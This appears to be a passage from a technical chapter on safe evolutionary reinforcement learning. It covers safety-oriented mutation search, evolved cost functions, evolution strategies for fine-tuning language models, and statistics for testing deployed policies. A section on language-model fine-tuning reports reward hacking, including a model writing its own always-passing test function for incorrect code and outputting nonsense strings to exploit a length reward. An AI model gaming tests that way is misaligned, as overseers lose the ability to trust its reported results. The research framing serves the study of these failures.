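4. Run the copies and the original, and keep the copies whose average return is at least as high and whose average cost is no higher than the original's.
5. From these and the original, choose the network that an estimated verification procedure rates safest, and continue training from it.

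For weight j, the mutation is

δⱼ = gⱼ / max(ωⱼ, ω′),

where gⱼ is the Gaussian noise and ωⱼ is the average of |∂y/∂θⱼ| over the network's outputs y and the sampled unsafe states. The floor ω′ prevents huge changes to weights that have almost no effect in those states.

Marchesini and colleagues tested SOS with PPO on tasks from Safety Gym, a set of simulated robot tasks with hazards, using ten random seeds. SOS kept returns close to those of plain PPO while reducing cost to about the level of PPO with a Lagrange multiplier. Of the constrained methods, the Lagrangian version stayed within its cost limit most reliably, but its returns were usually low, often because the robot stood still or drove in circles. CPO and IPO had higher returns but did not reliably meet the limit. SOS added only about 4% to the training time because the copies ran in parallel.

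SOS has no cost budget. For the comparison, Marchesini and colleagues set the other methods' cost limit to the cost SOS had reached by the end of training. SOS also never accepts a lower return to improve safety. Suppose the learner's network is candidate D, with a return of 85 and a cost of 6, and the search produces the other five candidates. A and F have higher returns and higher costs than D, and B, C and E have lower returns and lower costs. SOS rejects all five and keeps D, although D exceeds the budget of 5 and B, C and E do not.

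### Whether the mutations steer away from danger

The mutation formula does not bias the policy toward different actions near unsafe states, although Marchesini and colleagues describe their mutations as doing so. Gaussian noise is as likely to be positive as negative, and ωⱼ is an absolute value, so neither indicates which direction is safer. If the robot is too close to the table, a mutation is as likely to turn it toward the table as away from it.

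Dividing by sensitivity in unsafe states actually makes the behaviour there change less. Suppose a steering network has two weights. Near furniture, the command has a sensitivity of 10 to the first weight and 1 to the second. In open space, these sensitivities are reversed. With Gaussian noise of 0.1, the typical changes are:

| Where SOS measures sensitivity | Change in first weight | Change in second weight | Change in steering near furniture | Change in steering in open space |
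|---|---|---|---|---|
| Near furniture | 0.01 | 0.1 | 0.14 | 1.0 |
| In open space | 0.1 | 0.01 | 1.0 | 0.14 |

Using unsafe states therefore limits how much a mutation can change the policy's actions near furniture and allows larger changes elsewhere. This resembles the output-gradient mutations of Lehman, Chen and colleagues, but uses only the unsafe recorded states. Only selection favors policies with lower cost. Steering mutations away from danger would require an estimate of how each action affects later cost, which a cost critic provides.

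The choice of states seems to matter. In an ablation on one navigation task, Marchesini and colleagues replaced their mutations with ordinary Gaussian noise, and separately with output-gradient mutations that used arbitrary states. Both versions had lower returns and higher costs than SOS, and even than plain PPO. One explanation consistent with the formula is that SOS preserves the avoidance behaviour a network has already learned near hazards, while varying its route to them.

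The ablation also casts doubt on Marchesini and colleagues' claim that SOS can do no worse than the original learner. They reason that SOS keeps the original network if no copy is better. That would hold if the measurements were exact and the search used no training data. With noisy episodes, a worse copy can pass the test by luck, and the steps spent testing copies count toward the total.

*Safety-Informed Mutations for Evolutionary Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Marchesini and Amato, 2022) used the same mutation formula without the verification step. It selected a copy if its return was at least the learner's and its cost was lower. The tests covered a four-legged robot with 12 joints and a simulated wheeled robot that navigated by laser scans, again with ten seeds. On the four-legged robot, the method earned rewards comparable to those of CPO and IPO at a much lower cost, while Lagrangian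 PPO stayed within its cost limit but did not learn to walk. The comparison did not include ordinary mutations with the same selection rule, so it cannot separate the effect of the formula from that of selection.

### Evolving the cost function instead of the policy

Evolution can also design the cost signal for a gradient learner. *AutoCost* (He, Zhao and Liu, 2023) starts from the observation that CPO and Lagrangian PPO still violated constraints in Safety Gym with a cost limit of zero. The usual cost is 1 in an unsafe state and 0 elsewhere, so it gives no warning as the robot approaches a hazard. Lowering the limit to −1 made CPO safe but greatly reduced its reward, and did not help Lagrangian PPO.

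AutoCost adds a second cost, which a 41-parameter network computes from the robot's hazard sensors. The search keeps a population of 50 such networks. For each one, it trains a CPO agent and a Lagrangian PPO agent to convergence and measures their average violation under the original cost. The best 10% become parents, and mutation adds noise to their parameters or rescales them. If more than 10% of the population leads to no violations, the search ranks those networks by reward, much as Deb's rules do.

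He et al. report a search of seven generations, or up to 700 complete training runs, on one task with a simple robot. With the best cost function, both learners had zero measured violations on that task and three others, with five seeds each, but their rewards fell. The cost function also worked with a car-like robot. With a four-legged robot, only Lagrangian PPO learned a safe policy that earned useful reward, because CPO did not learn the task with or without the extra cost.

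The evolved function mainly assigns a cost to positions next to a hazard, which creates a safety margin. Tripling the margin by hand also eliminated violations but led to much lower reward. An evolution strategy could add up the evolved cost over an episode and include it in a policy's score, since the function stays fixed once the search ends and needs no critic. However, the zero-violation results describe policies at the end of training, and the agents still entered hazards while they learned.

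### What the critic restores and which guarantees it removes

A hybrid's critic can assign cost to single actions, such as the turn at step 40 that led to contact 20 steps later.

ECRL provides only part of this benefit because its critics predict reward and cost as one number. With λ = 0.5, a prediction of 40 could mean a return of 40 without contact, or a return of 50 with 20 steps of contact. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes the more common design, which has a separate critic for cost. That critic distinguishes the two cases and can supply the per-state cost estimate that a learned requirement needs.

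In exchange, several guarantees for black-box methods no longer apply:

- C-PG's convergence proof assumes unbiased gradient estimates, but a critic's errors bias the gradient.
- The constrained cross-entropy method's convergence proof assumes that every candidate comes from the search distribution. As Pourchot and Sigaud point out, this is no longer true of networks that have taken gradient steps.
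- LB-SGD keeps every trial feasible by limiting how far the weights can move, whereas an injected network may lie far outside the region known to be safe.

A shield's guarantee survives, because it does not depend on how the search produced the weights.

Testing the learner's network before injection would keep infeasible networks out of the population more often, but reliable tests take many episodes. In the ranking example, candidate D, which is one step over the budget, needed about 64. With a population of ten, a test of that length before each injection would use more episodes than six generations, although the learner can also train on the test episodes.

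## Fine-tuning language models with evolution strategies

A language model is also a policy. Its state is the prompt plus the text so far, its action is the next token (a word or part of a word), and its episode is one response. Developers first train it to predict text and then fine-tune it on tasks with a reward. When this fine-tuning starts, the model already has qualities worth protecting, such as general knowledge and a tendency to refuse dangerous requests. A common safeguard is to penalise the model for drifting from its original version.

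Researchers usually compare ES with group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which samples several responses to each prompt and uses backpropagation to make the tokens in better-than-average responses more likely. *Understanding Evolution Strategies for LLM Reasoning* (Ba, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) describes GRPO as having no critic and giving every token in a response the same credit. ES therefore loses less information relative to GRPO than it does relative to robot-learning methods that use a critic.

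### Thirty candidates for billions of weights

Qiu, Gan and colleagues (2025), in *Evolution Strategies at Scale*, fine-tuned all the weights of models with up to 14 billion parameters, mostly with a population of only 30. They used the basic ES update with standardised rewards and gave each complete response one reward. The program rebuilds each candidate's noise from a random seed, as in the 2017 method. It adds the noise to the weights one layer at a time and subtracts it after the candidate has answered the training prompts.

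Noise for 7 billion weights is as large as the model, but the program stores only the seeds and one layer of noise. The candidates use greedy decoding, always choosing the most likely token, so differences in reward come only from the weights.

In the Countdown task, a model must combine given numbers to reach a target. ES raised the accuracy of Qwen2.5-3B from 10% to 60.5%, while the best gradient method reached 43.8%.

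EGGROLL, the method from *Evolution Strategies at the Hyperscale*, makes much larger populations affordable. For a weight matrix W, it builds the noise from two thin matrices, often just two vectors a and b:

E = abᵀ.

Each weight matrix W can be perturbed by a rank-one matrix σabᵀ, where a and b are random vectors and σ sets the perturbation's scale. Perturbing a 4,096 × 4,096 matrix this way takes 8,192 random numbers instead of 16.8 million. For an input x, a candidate's layer computes Wx + σa(bᵀx), so all candidates share W and a graphics processor can run them in one batch. This made training about a hundred times faster for billion-parameter models with large populations. The update sums many rank-one perturbations, so it can have a much higher rank.

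The derivation of the ES update assumed a normal density, but the product of two normal vectors is not normally distributed. In *EGGROLL, Unrolled*, Kaya and Hashemi (2026) showed that the rank-one update still follows the true gradient if the score is a quadratic function of the weights. Otherwise, the leading error from using low rank is proportional to σ²/r, where r is the rank. They also constructed a score for which rank-one updates push the search away from a local maximum. That example used a 2 × 2 matrix and σ = 1, so it shows that the failure is possible, not that it is common. A pass-or-fail safety score is not quadratic, so the update isn't guaranteed to follow its true gradient.

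Rank-one perturbations add little noise to the update, raising its variance by only 0.098% at a width of 4,096. Kaya and Hashemi also halved the number of evaluations per noise direction by comparing each candidate with the average of the others instead of with its mirror image. In the same training time, this improved a 14-billion-parameter model's accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, by 7.9 percentage points.

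### The KL penalty as a response score

The penalty for drift uses the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, here between the response probabilities of the fine-tuned model π and the original model π₀. Gradient methods normally apply it token by token. The probability of a response is the product of its token probabilities, so its logarithm is a sum, and the divergence for a prompt x is

KL = E[Σₜ log(π(yₜ | x, y₁…yₜ₋₁) / π₀(yₜ | x, y₁…yₜ₋₁))],

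where the expectation is over responses y sampled from π. An ES can therefore score a response as

R − β · Σₜ log(π(yₜ | …) / π₀(yₜ | …)).

For example, if the fine-tuned model gives the two tokens of a response probabilities of 0.8 and 0.5, and the original model gives them 0.4 and 0.5, the sum of the log ratios is log 2 + log 1 = 0.69. With β = 0.1, the penalty lowers the response's reward by 0.07. The calculation requires one forward pass of the original model per response, but no critic or backpropagation. The penalty weight β could also be a Lagrange multiplier that enforces a limit on drift from the original model.

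Two details matter when moving the penalty to ES:

- Greedy decoding can hide drift. Suppose both models give the top token a probability of 0.6, but fine-tuning has moved the other 0.4 from a polite refusal to an insult. The greedy response is unchanged and its log ratio is 0. Comparing the full set of next-token probabilities at each position would reveal the change.
- The sum grows with the length of the response. At 0.01 per token, a 200-token response loses ten times as much as a 20-token one, which favours short answers. Dividing by length removes this effect, but then the score no longer measures the divergence of whole responses.

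### An experiment with short answers

Qiu and colleagues compared ES without a KL penalty to GRPO with various penalties. They trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct to give concise answers. The reward was the negative of the difference in length between the response and the shortest correct answer. This reward does not check correctness, so answering "9" to 3 + 5 gets the maximum reward. The model can therefore earn reward in unintended ways, which is called reward hacking.

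Training used only two prompts, and testing used eight others with 20 sampled responses each. The table gives the mean and standard deviation over four runs per setting, each with a different seed. Rewards range from 0 to 1, and a reward of 0.9 corresponds to an average length error of 200 characters.

| Method | β | Reward | KL divergence | Reward hacking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 0 | 0.867 ± 0.054 | 0.861 ± 0.614 | In some runs |
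| GRPO | 0.01 | 0.871 ± 0.060 | 1.354 ± 0.873 | In some runs |
| GRPO | 0.0167 | 0.911 ± 0.038 | 1.591 ± 0.811 | None observed |
| GRPO | 0.0464 | 0.881 ± 0.062 | 1.384 ± 1.187 | None observed |
| ES, σ = 0.001 | No penalty | 0.889 ± 0.004 | 0.274 ± 0.096 | None observed |
| ES, σ = 0.0015 | No penalty | 0.919 ± 0.008 | 0.813 ± 0.212 | None observed |

At the two lowest penalties, GRPO sometimes produced short strings of nonsense symbols. Qiu and colleagues left those runs out of the averages, so GRPO did worse at these penalties than the table shows. ES earned similar rewards with less divergence and much less variation between runs.

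The evidence that ES resists hacking is limited. All eight ES runs in the table were clean, but a method that hacked in one run out of five would have a 17% chance of producing the same result. The ES candidates also used greedy decoding during training, while GRPO sampled its tokens, so ES had fewer chances to find a nonsense symbol by accident. The experiment does not separate the effect of greedy decoding from that of the weight noise.

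### Narrow and broad exploits

Qiu and colleagues attribute the difference mainly to ES maximising the average reward of a population of perturbed models. They argue that models with weights similar to those of a hacked solution usually score poorly, so its average is low. The robustness to weight noise that Lehman and colleagues measured on a simulated humanoid comes from the same averaging.

A model with one weight shows when this protection works. Let honest behaviour earn 0.9 over a wide range of weights. Elsewhere, a hack earns 1 within a distance h of some weight and 0 outside it. With σ = 0.1, the average reward at the centre of the hack is:

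| Half-width h | Share of candidates that hack | Average reward | Better than honest behaviour? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 8% | 0.08 | No |
| 0.1 | 68% | 0.68 | No |
| 0.3 | 99.7% | 0.997 | Yes |

Evolution strategies (ES) average reward over neighbouring parameter settings, so they avoid reward hacks that work only in a narrow region of parameter space. The same averaging favours hacks that work across a broad region, where nearly all neighbouring settings are hacks too, and the search can settle there stably.

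Language models can exploit rewards in ways that survive small changes to their weights. In *Prompt Optimization Makes Reward Hacking Legible*, Biddulph and Carroll (2026) used an optimiser that rewrites a model's instructions and leaves its weights alone. It still found reward hacks, and the resulting prompts described them in plain language. A strategy that fits in a sentence probably doesn't depend on exact weight values. In coding experiments in *The Persona Hierarchy Model* (2026), a model trained with GRPO learned to define its own test function that always passes, and did so with an incorrect solution in 49.8% of responses. This trick works on any programming problem, so small weight changes would be unlikely to stop the model from using it.

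An ES would need a better reward or an added penalty to counter a broad exploit. Results from gradient training suggest that a KL penalty can also limit useful learning. In the same coding experiments, a heavier KL penalty suppressed the hack, but accuracy stayed within 3 points of the untrained model's. *Wrong the Same Way* (2026) explains why the penalty may not help when a grader accepts both correct answers and hacks. The penalty holds the model near its original mix of the two, which is useful only if that mix is better than the one training would reach. In one test where training was already reducing hacking, raising the penalty coefficient β to 0.3 removed that benefit and cut accuracy from 97.8% to 82.1%.

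### Forgetting and the random walk

A model that diverges little on eight short questions may still have lost other abilities. In *Evolutionary Strategies lead to Catastrophic Forgetting in LLMs* (January 2026), Abdi, Gupta and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-1.5B on 200 Countdown problems and tracked its accuracy on HellaSwag, a test of everyday reasoning. ES reached nearly its best Countdown score after about 200 updates, but HellaSwag accuracy kept falling and ended about 10% below its peak. Under GRPO, HellaSwag accuracy stayed stable. The version published in July, *Evolutionary Strategies at Scale lead to Catastrophic Forgetting*, keeps this conclusion.

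Abdi and colleagues also found GRPO slightly more accurate than ES in most comparisons, contrary to Qiu and colleagues. For Llama-3.2-1B on Countdown, the two teams' ES results were close, at 15.2% and 16.8%, but Abdi and colleagues reached 37.6% with GRPO, while Qiu and colleagues' best GRPO version reached 14.9%. The ranking therefore depends heavily on how well each team ran GRPO.

KL regularisation may confound the forgetting result. Abdi and colleagues name it as one of GRPO's safeguards against drift, but the ES implementation they used lacks it. Hoy, Wang and Pan removed this difference in *Matching Accuracy, Different Geometry* (first released in April 2026) by switching off GRPO's KL penalty. They trained Qwen3-4B on four tasks in sequence, with 100 ES updates per task.

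| After all four tasks | Original model | ES | GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge (MMLU) | 77.5% | 73.8% | 78.3% |
| Following instructions (IFEval) | 79.7% | 81.9% | 78.4% |
| Length of the weight change | 0 | 173.0 | 1.84 |

Fine-tuning with ES reduced the model's general knowledge but improved its ability to follow instructions. It moved the weights 87 to 107 times as far as GRPO did, depending on the stage.

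Hoy and colleagues explain the distance as a random walk. The irrelevant movement of about α√(m/N) per update, which Dailey and colleagues also derived, adds up over T updates to about

α√(mT/N).

With their settings (α = 0.00075, m = 4 billion, N = 30), this gives a distance of 87 after 100 updates and 173 after 400. The measured distances were 87.3 and 173.0, so noise alone accounts for nearly all the movement.

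Standardising the rewards keeps this walk going because it rescales reward differences to the same size even when the candidates perform almost equally well. That would explain why Abdi and colleagues saw forgetting continue after Countdown accuracy had levelled off. Quadrupling the population halves the distance walked but requires four times as many responses. Stopping after a quarter of the updates also halves it, and saves computation. In Hoy and colleagues' experiments, 300 updates per task gave the highest accuracy when each task was trained separately. When the tasks were trained in sequence, 300 updates caused clear losses on earlier tasks, which 100 updates largely avoided.

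A KL penalty can limit this drift only on the prompts used to compute it. When Hoy and colleagues trained a model on maths, its answers to chemistry questions shifted by a divergence of 0.62 under ES and 0.01 under GRPO. A penalty computed on the maths prompts would not have measured that shift directly. *Towards Continual Learning* (2026) reports a similar limit in gradient-based supervised fine-tuning. A weak penalty on the training task's responses left forgetting almost unchanged, and a stronger one could slow learning without restoring old abilities. To protect refusals, the penalty prompts would have to include requests that the original model refuses.

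### The reply about overfitting

In August 2026, Ba and colleagues argued that overfitting to a small training set explains the earlier forgetting better than drift does. They trained three models on GSM8K and a fourth on harder maths. ES again moved the weights far (41 to 44 times as far as GRPO), but the models largely kept their performance on other tasks. Undoing the many small weight changes barely affected accuracy on the training task, which supports the view that most of the movement does nothing useful.

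The case that ES preserves a model's other abilities is strongest on Pass@32, the chance that at least one of 32 sampled answers is correct. For all three GSM8K models, average Pass@32 on five other tasks rose under ES and fell under GRPO. Results for single-answer accuracy are more mixed. Llama-3.2-3B improved on GSM8K and on four of the five other tasks. Qwen2.5-7B got slightly worse on four of the five, and its GSM8K accuracy fell from 91.8% to 91.0%, so it preserved its abilities without learning the task. For safety, a wide range of answers can be a drawback, since one harmful answer in 32 may be enough to cause damage.

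These results show that large weight changes do not always cause broad forgetting. They do not show that overfitting caused the forgetting in Abdi and colleagues' experiment, because Ba and colleagues used not only more data but also different training tasks and held-out tests. The random-walk account predicts that drift depends on the number of updates, regardless of training set size. Varying the number of examples while keeping the number of updates fixed would help separate the two explanations.

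### Training under a harmlessness budget

Qiu and colleagues also suggest that models fine-tuned with ES are less likely to lose their ethical guardrails, but they did not test this. They argue from ES's resistance to reward hacking, but guardrails can also disappear through drift in directions that do not affect the reward. The tests in the forgetting dispute measured knowledge and skills, not refusals. According to its model card, *Qwen2.5 Math 7B ES*, which several of the same researchers trained, received no safety alignment.

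As of December 2026, no one appears to have published an experiment that trains a language model's weights with ES under an explicit limit on harm. *Beyond Average Safety* (2026) limits the probability that fine-tuning makes a model less safe than a reference model, but it enforces the limit by filtering gradients rather than using ES. It kept harm at or near the lowest level in nearly every comparison, with a modest loss of accuracy. *LCO* (2026) uses evolutionary search and has another language model judge safety, but it evolves an agent's candidate actions, not its weights.

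The missing experiment needs no new theory. Each candidate would answer a set of harmful requests as well as the training prompts, a judge would measure the share of harmful responses, and a Lagrange multiplier would set the weight of the penalty on that share. With 30 candidates and 200 harmful requests, this adds 6,000 responses per update. At a harm rate of 1%, each candidate would give only about two harmful responses, so a graded harm score would guide the search better than a count. The judge would also become part of the reward, and averaging over candidates would not remove a way of fooling it that works across many of them.

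## Testing the policy that the search returns

A harm rate or collision count recorded during training describes the candidates that the search ran. People usually deploy either the centre of the search distribution, which is a different network, or a candidate that the search picked because its measurements looked good. The training figures can be inaccurate for either one, so the chosen policy needs its own tests.

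### The cost of the centre

Suppose the robot in the furnished room finishes training with a mean cost of 5 over the perturbed policies, exactly on budget. Let C(θ) be the expected cost of the policy with weights θ. To second order, a perturbed policy costs

C(θ + σε) ≈ C(θ) + σ Σⱼ εⱼ ∂C/∂θⱼ + (σ²/2) Σⱼₖ εⱼεₖ ∂²C/∂θⱼ∂θₖ.

The noise values are independent, with mean 0 and variance 1. The middle term therefore averages to zero, and so does every product of two different noise values, which leaves

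E[C(θ + σε)] ≈ C(θ) + (σ²/2) Σⱼ ∂²C/∂θⱼ².

The difference between the two costs depends on how the cost curves around the centre. With 10,000 weights, σ = 0.02 and an average curvature of 0.5 per weight, the difference is 0.0002 × 5,000 = 1, so the centre's cost is 4. With an average curvature of −0.5, the centre's cost is 6, which exceeds the budget. Curvature is typically positive when a robot is in the middle of a wide gap, because most changes to the weights bring it closer to furniture. It is negative when most changes steer the robot away from something it is about to hit.

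The approximation fails if the cost jumps within the range of the noise. This happens with the thin table leg, which the centre always hits but only 8% of the perturbed policies hit. Lehman and colleagues give another example, a test function with a band of zero scores between two good regions. With σ = 0.18, an evolution strategy can cross the band because some candidates land on the far side. If the run stopped halfway across, it would return a centre that scores zero, even though the candidates' average score looked acceptable.

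### Guarantees for switching off the noise

Montenegro and colleagues proved a bound in 2024 that doesn't require the curvature. If moving the weights by a distance x changes the expected return by at most Lx, the centre's return differs from the average over the perturbed policies by at most Lσ√m, where m is the number of weights and σ is the standard deviation of the noise added to each weight. They also constructed a problem in which deploying the centre of the best search distribution loses at least 0.28Lσ√m, so no general bound can be much tighter.

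The same bound applies to costs. With L = 50 steps of contact per unit of weight and σ = 0.01, it allows a difference of 2 steps for 16 weights and 500 steps for a million weights. The second bound is useless for an episode of 100 steps, where the difference can't exceed 100.

In 2025, Montenegro and colleagues extended C-PG's convergence guarantee to the policy that remains when the noise is switched off after training. The extended guarantee requires more episodes. With estimated gradients, the number grows as ε⁻⁸ instead of ε⁻⁶ under the weaker form of gradient domination (ψ = 1), and as ε⁻⁶ instead of ε⁻⁴ under the stronger form (ψ = 2). Halving the error ε therefore multiplies the number of episodes by 256 under the weaker form and by 64 under the stronger, ignoring logarithmic factors.

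These rates assume that σ and the regularisation weight ω both shrink in proportion to ε. However, the bound includes an error proportional to σ times the largest multiplier the algorithm allows, and this multiplier grows as 1/ω. The ratio σ/ω stays fixed, so this error stays constant as ε shrinks. Montenegro and colleagues also warn that such a small σ may slow learning too much in practice.

In their experiments on Swimmer and Hopper, they trained policies at five noise levels and then switched the noise off. The cost changed more at higher noise levels, for both weight noise and action noise. On the linear control problem, removing action noise lowered the cost enough for the policies to meet the limit consistently, while removing weight noise changed almost nothing. On the robot control task with a budget of 1,000, the noise-free policies violated the limit less than the noisy ones.

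The choice of costs partly explains these good results. The costs were quadratic or measured control effort, and noise tends to increase such costs. For example, if the cost is the squared action a², noise with variance v raises its average to a² + v. Noise doesn't necessarily increase contact with furniture, so the results don't show that switching off the noise makes a robot safer around obstacles.

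One could avoid the problem by deploying the search distribution and drawing new weights for every episode. The constraint would then apply to the same distribution as in training, but Montenegro and colleagues note that stochastic controllers are often undesirable because they are less robust, safe and traceable. It is usually simpler to run the distribution's centre without noise and measure its constraint cost.

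### Why the winner looks better than it is

Suppose 100 candidates all have a true mean cost of 6, one step over the budget of 5, and the search measures each with a standard error of 2. The lowest of the 100 readings will be about 1 on average. If the search returns this candidate with its original reading, it will report an unsafe policy as safe.

Measuring every candidate more accurately would help, but it takes many more episodes. The figures in the table are calculated for an episode cost with a standard deviation of 4, as in the ranking example.

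| Episodes per candidate | Total episodes | Standard error | Expected lowest reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 400 | 2 | 1.0 |
| 16 | 1,600 | 1 | 3.5 |
| 64 | 6,400 | 0.5 | 4.7 |
| 256 | 25,600 | 0.25 | 5.4 |

Even with 6,400 episodes, the winner still appears to meet the budget. Retesting only the winner on 64 fresh episodes gives an unbiased estimate, because those episodes played no part in choosing it. This estimate averages 6 and falls below 5 only about 2% of the time.

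The problem is well known in quality-diversity search, a branch of evolutionary computation that collects an archive of varied, high-scoring solutions. *Uncertain Quality-Diversity* (2023) explains that standard algorithms keep solutions that scored well once by luck, even against better ones. *Don't Bet on Luck Alone* (2023) calls the archive that the search reports "illusory" and compares it with a corrected version. *Benchmarking Quality-Diversity Algorithms on Neuroevolution for Reinforcement Learning* (2022) builds such a corrected archive by re-evaluating every stored network after the search. *Empirical analysis of PGA-MAP-Elites for Neuroevolution in Uncertain Domains* (2022) also reports how much the best score drops on re-evaluation, and keeps the new results out of the search. These papers correct fitness, but the same procedure works for cost.

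Choosing between finalists on their retest scores brings some of the bias back. If 20 finalists all have a true cost of 6 and each runs 100 fresh episodes, the lowest measured cost averages about 5.3, so the winner needs to be tested again on new episodes. Lehman and colleagues did this with their genetic algorithm. They scored candidates on 5 episodes, ran the top 20 for another 100 each to choose one, and measured the chosen network's return over 1,000 trials.

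An ES returns a centre instead of a single lucky candidate, but a developer can still introduce selection bias. This happens when they save the centre every ten generations and keep the one with the lowest measured cost, or when they pick the best of several random seeds.

### How many clean episodes a claim needs

If a policy violates a rule in a fraction p of episodes, it completes n independent episodes without a violation with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% and solving for p gives approximately

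p = −ln(0.05)/n ≈ 3/n.

If a policy completes n test episodes without a violation, its violation rate is below about 3/n with 95% confidence. Showing that the rate is below 1 in 1,000 therefore takes about 3,000 episodes without a violation.

| Violations observed | 95% upper limit on the rate | Episodes needed to claim under 1 in 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.0/n | 3,000 |
| 1 | 4.7/n | 4,700 |
| 2 | 6.3/n | 6,300 |

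Running 3,000 two-minute episodes on a physical robot takes 100 hours. The result can also put an upper bound on the mean cost per episode. If the robot touches nothing in 3,000 episodes of at most 100 steps each, its mean cost is below 100 × 0.001 = 0.1 at the same confidence level.

The calculation requires independent episodes, run under the conditions in which the policy will be used. If the danger depends mainly on the room layout, 3,000 episodes in 50 rooms are closer to 50 tests than to 3,000, and they only show that the share of dangerous rooms is below about 6%. Lehman warns that simulations may lack the rare situations that matter most for safety, and running more episodes in the same simulator cannot fix this.

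The developer also has to fix the number of episodes in advance and count every policy tested. A policy with a true rate of 1 in 1,000 has a 5% chance of passing the 3,000-episode test. If the developer tests 20 such policies, the chance that at least one passes is 64%.

### Testing with the shield off

A shield can make a dangerous policy score as well as a safe one, so a policy trained behind a shield needs two further measurements. The tester counts how many times the shield intervenes per episode, and also runs the policy in simulation without the shield, from the same starting positions, to count violations.

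The number of shield interventions and the number of collisions without the shield cannot replace each other, because the rest of the episode takes a different course once the shield changes an action. A policy with 40 interventions may rarely collide without the shield if the shield is overcautious, while a policy with one intervention may collide every time if that correction is what keeps it away from the table.

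The shield-off result shows how much safety depends on the shield working. Suppose a fault disables the shield in 1% of episodes, and the policy has a violation in 30% of episodes without it. If the shield prevents all violations while it works, violations occur in 0.3% of episodes overall. To bring this below 0.1%, the policy's violation rate without the shield must fall below 10%. This assumes that faults occur independently of dangerous situations. A broken distance sensor could give both the policy and the shield wrong readings, so the tester should also simulate such faults.

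### Checking input-output properties

Episodes test only the situations that the robot happens to meet. An input-output property covers a whole range of sensor readings at once, for example:

If the distance ahead is between 0 and 30 centimetres, the speed must be at most 0.2 metres per second.

Interval verification tries to prove such a property by calculating the range of possible outputs, layer by layer. If an input lies between l and u, its contribution to the next neuron through a weight w lies between

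max(w, 0)·l + min(w, 0)·u and max(w, 0)·u + min(w, 0)·l.

A positive weight makes its smallest contribution when its input is smallest, and a negative weight when its input is largest. The method adds the smallest contributions and the bias to get the lower end of a neuron's range, and the largest contributions and the bias to get the upper end. It then applies the activation function to both ends. This works for any function that never decreases, such as ReLU, which replaces negative values with 0. If the network's final output range lies within the permitted outputs, the property holds for every input in the input range, including inputs that no episode has produced.

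The calculated range can be too wide. Suppose the input x is between 0 and 1, two hidden neurons both equal x, and the speed is the first minus the second. The speed is always 0, but the method treats the neurons as independent and gives a range of −1 to 1, so it can't prove that the speed never exceeds 0.2. Splitting the input range into five equal parts narrows the range for each part to between −0.2 and 0.2, which proves it. With ten inputs, however, splitting each into five parts gives almost 10 million cases.

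Marchesini and colleagues needed a faster check because Safety-Oriented Search compares several networks during training. Their violation score is the share of a property's input range for which the network chooses a forbidden output. They estimate it by running sampled inputs through the network and using the smallest and largest outputs in place of the calculated limits. One version samples from stored unsafe states and takes about half as long.

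Their three properties required the robot to turn away or reverse when hazards were too close in front, or in front and to one side. Together, these properties covered 98.7% of the unsafe states that the robot visited. The estimate was more than 73.8 times faster than a formal verification tool. With 60 samples, its violation score differed from the formal one by less than 0.5 percentage points. Training took a couple of hours, but formal verification would have extended it to more than 48 hours.

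Sampling does not provide the guarantee because the samples may miss the worst output. If 1% of the input range leads to a forbidden action, 60 random samples miss it 55% of the time. By the 3/n rule, 60 samples with no forbidden action show only that the share is below about 5%. Interval verification may fail to prove a property that holds, but it never proves one that doesn't. It is sensible to use sampling during the search and interval verification on the final policy, which needs checking only once.

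Both methods need the network's weights or outputs but no critic, so they work for an evolved network as well as for any other. Writing the properties is harder. Marchesini and colleagues wrote theirs by hand, and they skipped verification for a four-legged robot because writing useful properties would have required knowing how its joints move. A proved property also covers only the network's choice at one step, so a robot that obeys the speed limit can still slide into a table on a wet floor.

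### What to report

A report on the policy should contain enough detail for a reader to repeat these calculations. For the robot, it might contain the following:

| Item | Example |
|---|---|
| Deployed policy | Centre after 300 generations, without noise; σ = 0.02 in training |
| Selection | Best of 30 saved centres from three random seeds |
| Fresh test | 3,000 episodes, each in a newly generated room, with the shield on |
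| Cost | Mean of 4.2 against a budget of 5; standard error 0.07 |
| Serious accidents | No toppled bookcase, so under 1 in 1,000 with 95% confidence |
| Shield | 2 interventions per episode; a bookcase toppled in 0.4% of 3,000 simulated episodes without it |
| Properties | Speed limit near furniture, proved by interval verification |
| Training | 30,000 simulated episodes with 1,900 toppled bookcases; none on the physical robot |

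The last row matters because two searches can return equally safe policies after causing very different amounts of damage. The count should include every candidate that ran, because a learning curve for the centre alone leaves out the perturbed policies, which ran most of the episodes and may have caused most of the accidents.
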